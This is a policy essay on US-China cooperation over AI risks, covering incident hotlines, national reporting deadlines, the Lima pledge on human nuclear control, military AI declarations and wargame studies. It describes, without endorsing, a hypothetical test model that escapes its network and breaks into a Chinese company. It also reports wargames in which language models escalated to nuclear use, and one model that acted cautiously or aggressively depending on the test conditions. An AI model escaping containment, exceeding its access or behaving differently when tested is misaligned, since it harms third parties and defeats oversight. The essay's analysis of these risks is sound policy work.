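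Al-Sayed also argues that AI is fundamentally different from nuclear weapons because governments own their missiles and know when they launch one, while private companies own the frontier models. She concludes that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable. That goes too far, since companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 that a government could have passed on. But she is right about the channel's main weakness, which is that governments may not learn of an incident unless the company reports it.

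The convention on early notice of nuclear accidents is a closer match for AI in this respect. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the disaster, governments adopted the convention, which requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith" of an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then further details such as its likely cause and any protective measures. It should also promptly answer questions from affected countries. Both the United States and China joined the convention.

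Unlike the convention, the health regulations set deadlines in hours. A government has 48 hours to assess an event after learning of it, and 24 more to notify the WHO if the event qualifies. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm information from other sources, and the government should give an initial reply within 24 hours. On January 1, 2020, the WHO asked China about reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and Chinese officials answered on January 3, after the deadline. An AI channel should likewise let governments ask questions as well as send warnings, so that it can still help when the responsible government does not yet know that anything has happened.

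### Who would staff the line

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear centre, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. This would keep technicians close to the channel, but a warning could pass through four agencies before it reached someone able to act on it, unless the technicians could talk directly after the first message.

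The existing military telephone line would be a poor substitute. Elmgren and Koh report that officials need to give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned of AI incidents that would leave one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Their proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A company's report is unlikely to pass through two bureaucracies in minutes, so for the fastest incidents, the duty officers would have to start talking before either side knew what had happened.

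Companies could take part more directly. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue whose subgroups would include industry representatives and technical officials. Participants would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modeled on the 1998 military maritime agreement, whose meetings have survived many disputes, although the two militaries took five months to discuss the Hainan collision there.

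### Deadlines in California, New York and China

A government cannot pass on what nobody has told it, so the speed of the channel depends partly on domestic law.

| Place | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
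| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |
| China, since November 2025 | Operators of networks that suffer a serious cybersecurity incident | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators |

The American state laws require the company whose model went wrong to report an incident, while the Chinese rule puts that duty on the organisation whose network was harmed. If an American model broke into a Chinese company, Beijing could learn of the break-in long before Washington did. California's definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so most of the intrusions of 2026 would probably not have qualified. Neither state law sets a deadline for telling the federal government, which would have to send the warning.

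Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperation first while Washington moved slowly. California could usefully shorten its own deadline. But it cannot tell Beijing that an American intelligence agency was not behind a cyberattack, which may be what Beijing most wants to know.

American companies also publish more about their problems. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks. Chinese companies may report such risks to their regulators privately, but Washington would still have to rely on Beijing for news of accidents at Chinese companies, while Beijing could read about many American accidents in the press. Reports from victims would reduce this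 dependence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that accept reports from users and victims as well as companies.

### One intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability over a winter weekend. At 10 p.m. on Friday in California (2 p.m. on Saturday in Beijing), the model leaves its test network through a connection that should have been closed. It enters the computers of a Chinese delivery company with records on 20 million customers, and at first nobody in either country knows.

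Three hours later, the Chinese company's staff notice an intruder using American IP addresses. They cannot rule out that the intruder has copied customer records, so the four-hour deadline applies, and they tell the provincial regulator at hour 7. Because so many people may be affected, the provincial regulator has one hour to tell the national regulator. By hour 8, Beijing knows that someone in the United States has broken into a large Chinese company, but has no explanation.

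At hour 11, on Saturday morning in California, an engineer checks the overnight test, sees the outside connections and stops the model. Two hours later the American company confirms who the victim is. It calls CAISI at hour 14, which is 3 p.m. in Washington, rather than taking days to consult its lawyers first.

American officials now have to establish that the model has stopped and that the company's records are consistent with an accident. They also have to decide what to say about their own spies. An American agency might have an unrelated operation against the same delivery company, so a promise that no American agency had ever touched its network could be false. The warning should therefore say only that this activity came from a company's test. Four hours may be enough if the duty officer has standing authority to send a short first notice, but it may take until Sunday if a cabinet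 secretary has to approve the notice on a Saturday evening.

The notice goes out at hour 18, which is 8 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing. Following the nuclear convention, it gives the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, the suspected cause and the steps taken to stop it. It lists the addresses the model used, so the victim can check the account against its own records. It includes a technical contact and a commitment to send another message within 24 hours. It leaves out the model's test scores, because they would show Beijing how far ahead the American company was and would not help the victim.

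Beijing acknowledges the notice within an hour. By noon, the delivery company has matched the addresses and isolated the affected machines, and Chinese technicians send questions about the records. The regulator also has to pass the warning to the army and the intelligence services, which may be preparing their own response. Otherwise the warning would be useless, as Norway's was in January 1995, when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack because the advance notice had never reached them.

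In this version Beijing waits ten hours for an explanation. The wait depends mostly on when the American company makes its report:

| What prompts the warning | Warning sent | Beijing's wait |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports within an hour of confirming the victim | Hour 18 | 10 hours |
| Beijing asks at hour 9, and Washington contacts the companies | Hour 15 | 7 hours |
| The company takes the 72 hours that New York allows | Hour 89 | More than 3 days |
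| The company takes the 15 days that California allows | Hour 377 | More than 15 days |

The second row assumes that Washington finds the right company in two hours and again takes four to decide. A question from Beijing saves only three hours because the engineer happened to check the test on Saturday morning. If the company had noticed nothing for months, as happened in some cases in 2026, the question might have been the only way to find out about the incident.

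The case would be harder if a Chinese open-weight model broke into an American company. Anyone can run such a model, so its developer might not know about the break-in and Beijing might have no report to pass on. Washington could still ask Chinese officials who was running the model, but they could honestly answer that they did not know.

### Whether a warning should be a duty

The Chinese and American proposals differ most on whether governments must use the channel. Yuyuan Tantian wants rules with consequences, while Elmgren and Koh want notices to be voluntary and choose the word "notification" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction. It describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated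 government body, and information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention.

A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, especially with an American administration that rejects anything resembling global governance. But if either government may stay silent whenever it likes, the other can't infer from its silence that nothing has happened, and neither has accepted much responsibility. The nuclear convention requires countries to report the most dangerous accidents and lets them choose whether to report others. An AI agreement could similarly require reports for only a short list of events and leave other reports voluntary.

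### Blame, secrets, false alarms and silence

A government that warns its rival may seem to admit fault. A warning can also bring penalties, as South Africa found in November 2021, when its scientists announced the omicron variant of the coronavirus and many countries, including the United States, restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel and handle hostile acts by states elsewhere. The governments could add that a notice is not an admission of liability and that neither will use it as grounds for sanctions. This would remove the penalty that the two governments control, though the delivery company could still sue and Chinese newspapers could still blame Washington.

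The second worry is that warnings reveal secrets. If American spies discovered a runaway model inside a Chinese laboratory, a warning would show Beijing that they were watching it. Bessent's description avoids most of this problem, since each government would report on its own country's models and could learn about them from its own companies. A fixed form also limits what an official can give away by accident. A difficulty remains if the test model has discovered a flaw in widely used software. The victim needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but Beijing could use that knowledge against others. Washington could tell the software's maker first and advise the victim to disconnect the affected machines until a repair is ready.

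Warnings can also be false. An engineer may misread a log, a criminal may impersonate an official, or a government may attack its rival and call it an accident. Codes can authenticate the sender, and senders can mark the facts in each notice as confirmed or provisional. Deliberate deception is harder to prevent, so the receiving government should check the claims in a notice and not lower its defences because of them. In the delivery company's case, it could check the addresses within hours, and the later review could compare both sides' records in full. The government could believe that one such incident was an accident, but it would have good reason to reject that explanation for several in a row at military bases.

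The last objection is that nobody will answer, as Chinese officers have declined to do in several crises. Elmgren and Koh would house the channel in civilian agencies and use it regularly outside emergencies. Civilian status helps less than they hope, because Beijing also suspended civilian talks on climate and drugs in 2022. Written messages are a better protection than telephone calls because they arrive even if the recipient refuses to reply, and Beijing would have good reason to read one about an American model inside a Chinese network. Daily test messages would show whether the equipment works and whether someone is at the desk. The two governments would have to hold a drill to learn whether that person can reach a technician on nights and weekends.

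## Human control of nuclear weapons and limits on military AI

The incident channel is meant for accidents. The two governments have published only one specific shared commitment on the deliberate use of weapons. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The sentence from Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the main Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need.

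The accounts differ more on other military uses of AI. The American account adds that the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks carefully and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The main Chinese account, which the ministry posted at 8:28 a.m. on November 17, omits this statement. A spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later and includes it. So Beijing also accepted the broader statement but gave it less prominence. The statement commits neither country to much, because any military would say it develops AI prudently.

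Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement about nuclear weapons before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* quotes him saying that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He thought the long-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in this field.

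The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that recommends targets or any conventional weapon. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, distinguishes that decision from the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Both countries have been exploring this use of AI and can continue without breaking the commitment.

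Even a largely automatic launch system might comply with a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which was designed to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Once activated, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it could not, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a bunker. The officers would still have made the decision, but without contact with their leaders and based on the system's evidence of an attack.

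Attacks with conventional weapons can lead to nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, American targeting software recommends striking a group of DF-26 launchers because they threaten an airbase, and an officer approves the strike. If some of the launchers turn out to have been assigned to nuclear missions, Chinese leaders might believe that the United States is trying to destroy their nuclear force. The software's recommendation could therefore make nuclear war more likely even though no machine decided to use a nuclear weapon.

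### Whether Trump and Xi have reaffirmed it

No public text shows Trump and Xi repeating the Lima pledge together. The closest is Bessent's account, reported by Reuters, of their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A nuclear strike is a major military action, so his version would include the Lima pledge.

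Bessent's two phrases describe very different rules, one covering "any" military decision and the other covering "major" actions. Only the broader rule would forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980. In that mode, the gun can find, track and fire on an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor, who might have only seconds to act. The US government almost certainly means the narrower rule. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, which is more plausible for nuclear weapons than for drones.

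The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but doesn't mention nuclear weapons or military decisions.

Trump and Xi had an opportunity to repeat the pledge that day, when they also met Vladimir Putin and issued a three-way declaration. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts, and does not include AI.

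The promised dialogue could still cover AI in nuclear command. Even holding it would be notable, since China has long refused formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile.

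Neither government has withdrawn the Lima statement, and Chinese experts still treat it as valid. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS called it an existing consensus in May 2026 and wanted to build on it, according to aisafetychina. In the United States, a defence law that Biden signed in December 2024 states that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A new president cannot drop that law unless Congress repeals it. The pledge therefore seems to be in force, though Biden, one of the two leaders who made it, has left office and his successor has not endorsed it.

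### From sensor to order

An American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. If satellites detected missiles launched from another country, the warning would pass through several stages before reaching the president, and AI could play a part in each.

| Stage | What AI might do | How it could shape the choice | Does the Lima statement apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out a launch from satellite and radar signals | A false alarm starts the countdown | No |
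| Assessment | Estimate the number of missiles, their origin and their targets | One confident figure can hide doubts about the data | No |
| Options | Match weapons to targets and estimate casualties | The list may leave out waiting, or rank it last | No |
| Decision | Predict how the enemy would respond | A persuasive forecast can settle the matter | Yes, but it does not exclude advice from AI |
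| Order | Route and check messages to the forces | An error could delay an order or a cancellation | Unclear |

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a submarine close to the coast takes much less. After detection, assessment and a conference call, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the missiles land. The president cannot recheck the sensor data in that time and has to rely on a summary of it.

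A summary can mislead even if the system behind it is very accurate. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of a severe crisis is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Over 10 million crisis days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only 9%. A president who heard that the system was "99% accurate" might assume that an alarm was probably real.

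The standard protection is a second sensor of a different type, such as a radar that checks what a satellite has detected. If the second sensor's errors are equally rare and independent of the first's, both systems would sound the alarm for about 980 of the real attacks and only about 10 of the false ones, so an attack would be real 99% of the time when both did. But if one AI model interprets both sensors, it may make the same mistake twice. The second alarm would then raise the probability of a real attack only slightly above the original 9%, although the president would hear that two systems had confirmed the attack.

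People have rejected some false alarms from military systems and trusted others. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. A human formally controlled the decision to fire, but the crew had about a minute to make it. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

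Excluding AI from nuclear decisions does not guarantee better judgement. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it as climbing. A good AI system might have pointed out the contradiction. This is a serious argument for using AI in early warning, where it could also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and such a ban would also rule out these benefits.

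China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. If Chinese leaders were willing to wait for a warhead to explode before retaliating, a false warning would matter less, because no explosion would follow. But the Pentagon believes that China is developing the ability to launch on warning, which the United States already has. Chinese leaders would then face the same short deadline as American leaders and depend on a summary in the same way.

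### What would make the pledge work in practice

At Lima, Xi told Biden that countries should match words with actions. To do so with the Lima pledge on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both armed forces would first have to write it into their own rules. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends this commitment beyond the Lima pledge to the stages before a decision, where most of the danger lies. China has not published an equivalent. If it did, officers in each country would at least have an order to follow, and foreign diplomats could ask about its wording.

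The governments would also need to agree on what human control requires. A useful definition would require that the person have enough time to decide, evidence from at least one source that the AI model has not interpreted, and the power to refuse. It would also require that nothing launch if nobody answers, which would exclude a machine that fires unless someone stops it. To meet the evidence requirement, each military would have to keep one sensor's data separate from the model's. Engineers could build this separation into the system without showing it to the other country.

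Sun proposes that more nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, join the consensus, and that China and the United States work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks, with "red lines" that both can accept. The second proposal matters more for the two countries, because the consensus would still be vague if more governments joined it.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests a modest start on testing. Either government could share its analysis of a specific military system, particularly one that uses AI, and explain why it considers the system dangerous. The other could then comment or correct mistaken assumptions. This has an advantage over asking for information directly, because the country that speaks first reveals its fears without disclosing its own designs. For example, if American analysts wrongly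 believed that a Chinese command system could pass on launch orders without an officer, Chinese officials would have a strong reason to correct them. But the officials could also lie, and outsiders could not inspect the software to check their answer.

The United States and China could safely discuss some general questions, such as how each military tests a warning system with data unlike any it has processed before, what happens when two sensors disagree, and how often operators practise rejecting an alarm. The answers would reveal little about a particular weakness, whereas the test data might show an attacker how to deceive the system.

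The easiest addition would be for each military to announce when it has introduced AI into part of its warning system, without saying how the software works. The two militaries could do this through their voluntary 2014 arrangement on notice of major military activities. Advance notice of nuclear activities has some precedent. In September 2024 China told the United States and several other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction.

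None of this would let either country verify the pledge. Satellites can't show whether software has the authority to launch, and changing a few lines of code could grant that authority overnight. But the pledge depends less on verification than a limit on AI training does, because a leader gains almost nothing from secretly giving up control of nuclear weapons, except perhaps the assurance that retaliation would follow a surprise attack. Leaders are more tempted to let machines do more of the work that precedes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Lima sentence allows that.

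### Declarations and votes

The two countries have also had chances to accept wider rules on military AI. Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have each produced a non-binding text. The United States wrote its own declaration, and Mexico and other countries raised nuclear command at the UN General Assembly.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
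| US Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised in November | Wrote it | Has not endorsed it |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Committee vote in November 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| REAIM final text, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The call to action from The Hague was the first and vaguest of the summit texts on military AI, and the only one that both the United States and China supported. It invited governments to develop and use military AI responsibly but did not prohibit anything.

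The US Political Declaration is somewhat more specific. It asks states to test military AI for clearly defined uses, train the people who operate it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States removed that line before other countries began joining in November 2023. More than 50 have since joined. Beijing would have had to accept rules that Washington drafted alone. Cai Cuihong and other Chinese scholars also object to such rules in civilian AI.

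In its December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for prudence and human control, warned against using AI to seek absolute military superiority, and said it preferred that rules be written at the United Nations. After the Seoul summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China would stay open and constructive, but did not explain in detail why it had not endorsed the Blueprint. One possible reason is that the Blueprint repeated the broad wording on nuclear weapons that Washington had dropped from its own declaration. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima, so he evidently did not object to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

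In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 115 countries voted for the resolution encouraging nuclear-armed states to keep nuclear command systems that use AI under human control and oversight, 8 voted against it and 44 abstained. The United States had already promised this in its own policy, so it probably voted against the resolution because it rejects international rules about its nuclear forces, not because it rejects the principle. China abstained, although it usually wants the UN to lead on AI. It says that the countries with the largest arsenals should act first, and a country with a smaller arsenal may also want to keep its command system secret to protect it from attack.

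The Biden administration had promoted these texts, but by the A Coruña summit the Trump administration was in office, and it distrusts most international rules on AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the resulting text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did.

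Both militaries have strong reasons to avoid limits on AI in conventional war. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, largely to offset China's greater number of ships, missiles and people. Chinese strategists expect future wars to be "intelligentised", with AI speeding up every decision. Autonomy is also most useful to drones when the enemy is jamming their radio links, which each side expects the other to do.

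Washington and Beijing could both promise human control over military AI and still keep nearly every weapon they are developing, because of how each defines its limits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can be low for a weapon that defends a ship. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which would have to be lethal, operate without any human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn to exceed what their makers expected. A weapon would have to meet all of these criteria to be banned, so a drone with an off switch would not qualify.

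### What the wargames found

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how AI might advise leaders or act in their place. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with people in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the study, 214 national security experts played in teams, and language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, simulated such teams and chose from the same actions.

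The experts and the models agreed on many broad choices but differed on specific actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model was playing and on whether it first simulated a discussion among the team members. In these discussions, the simulated players agreed far too easily. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a reason to be wary of using such models to predict how a particular foreign leader would behave. But the models are old, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

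Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

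At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to surrender or give way, even when they were losing badly. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the conditions. It was restrained in games with no fixed end, and usually lost. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won most of the time. A military that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it was a cautious adviser. American and Chinese testers could tell each other about this kind of failure without revealing war plans, and could agree to always test AI advisers both with and without a deadline.

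The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. The same three models played all the games, the rules rewarded winning, and the games had no real consequences. The models also acted as leaders, whereas under the Lima pledge they could only advise one. A president can ignore the advice, consult a general or call the other side. Payne did not run the same games with human players for comparison, and people also use nuclear weapons in wargames, although no real leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. Proud Prophet, a large American exercise in 1983 that included senior officials, escalated to an all-out nuclear exchange.

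Simulations also cannot show what software the two governments use, how much their officers trust it or whether an anxious leader would follow its advice. All three models Payne used have newer successors that may behave differently. His study is better evidence about testing, because it shows that a model's caution can depend on a detail of the scenario that testers might not think to change.

### Rules for encounters between machines

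In January 2021 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, published *AI and International Stability* at the Center for a New American Security. They proposed confidence-building measures for military AI. Some were general, such as expert dialogues and more openness about how militaries test their systems. Others addressed particular dangers. Nuclear powers could promise strict human control over launches and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Countries could also mark their autonomous systems clearly and keep them out of certain areas.

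Their most original proposal was an international agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union required their navies to keep clear of each other, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals. It did not limit how many ships each country had. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

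Autonomous systems add the problem that their owners may not know why they did something. If a Chinese pilot flies too close to an American ship, Chinese commanders can ask the pilot why. If a drone boat does it, the cause might be an order, a faulty sensor or an interaction between two programs that nobody tested together. In 2011, such an interaction between two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million. One program always charged slightly less than its competitor and the other always charged about 27% more, rules that were each sensible on their own. Two patrol boats could create a confrontation in the same way, but much faster, if each responded to the other by moving a little closer or speeding up.

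An agreement could require uncrewed vessels to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance and never fire first in peacetime. After a collision, each side would preserve the vessel's records and explain within a fixed time whether the vessel had acted on orders. But a predictable machine is easy to exploit. A rival that knows a drone boat always turns away at 500 metres can herd the boat wherever it likes. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a few minimum rules and keeping the rest of the vessels' programming secret.

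Simpler machines have already been involved in incidents. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, close to the ship that had launched it. China returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Restraint can therefore be easier when a machine has no crew, though a rival may also take more risks against it.

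Governments have adopted the easier measures on Horowitz and Scharre's list. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 and worked on its revised directive on autonomous weapons and on the Political Declaration. The United States and China pledged in Lima to keep nuclear launches under human control, and they have held official talks on AI. Governments have made no progress on the harder measures. Russia has continued to develop Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and announced a successful test in October 2025. The United States and China have no public agreement on incidents between autonomous systems.

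The simplest first step would be to add a section on uncrewed craft to the 2014 US-China rules for ships and aircraft, which the two countries wrote mainly for crewed craft. Their officers already review those rules every year. The new section could apply to any vessel or aircraft without a person on board, whatever software controlled it, so the countries would not have to define AI. But pilots and sailors have recorded many breaches of the existing rules, and a drone's owner would find it even easier to blame a breach on a malfunction.
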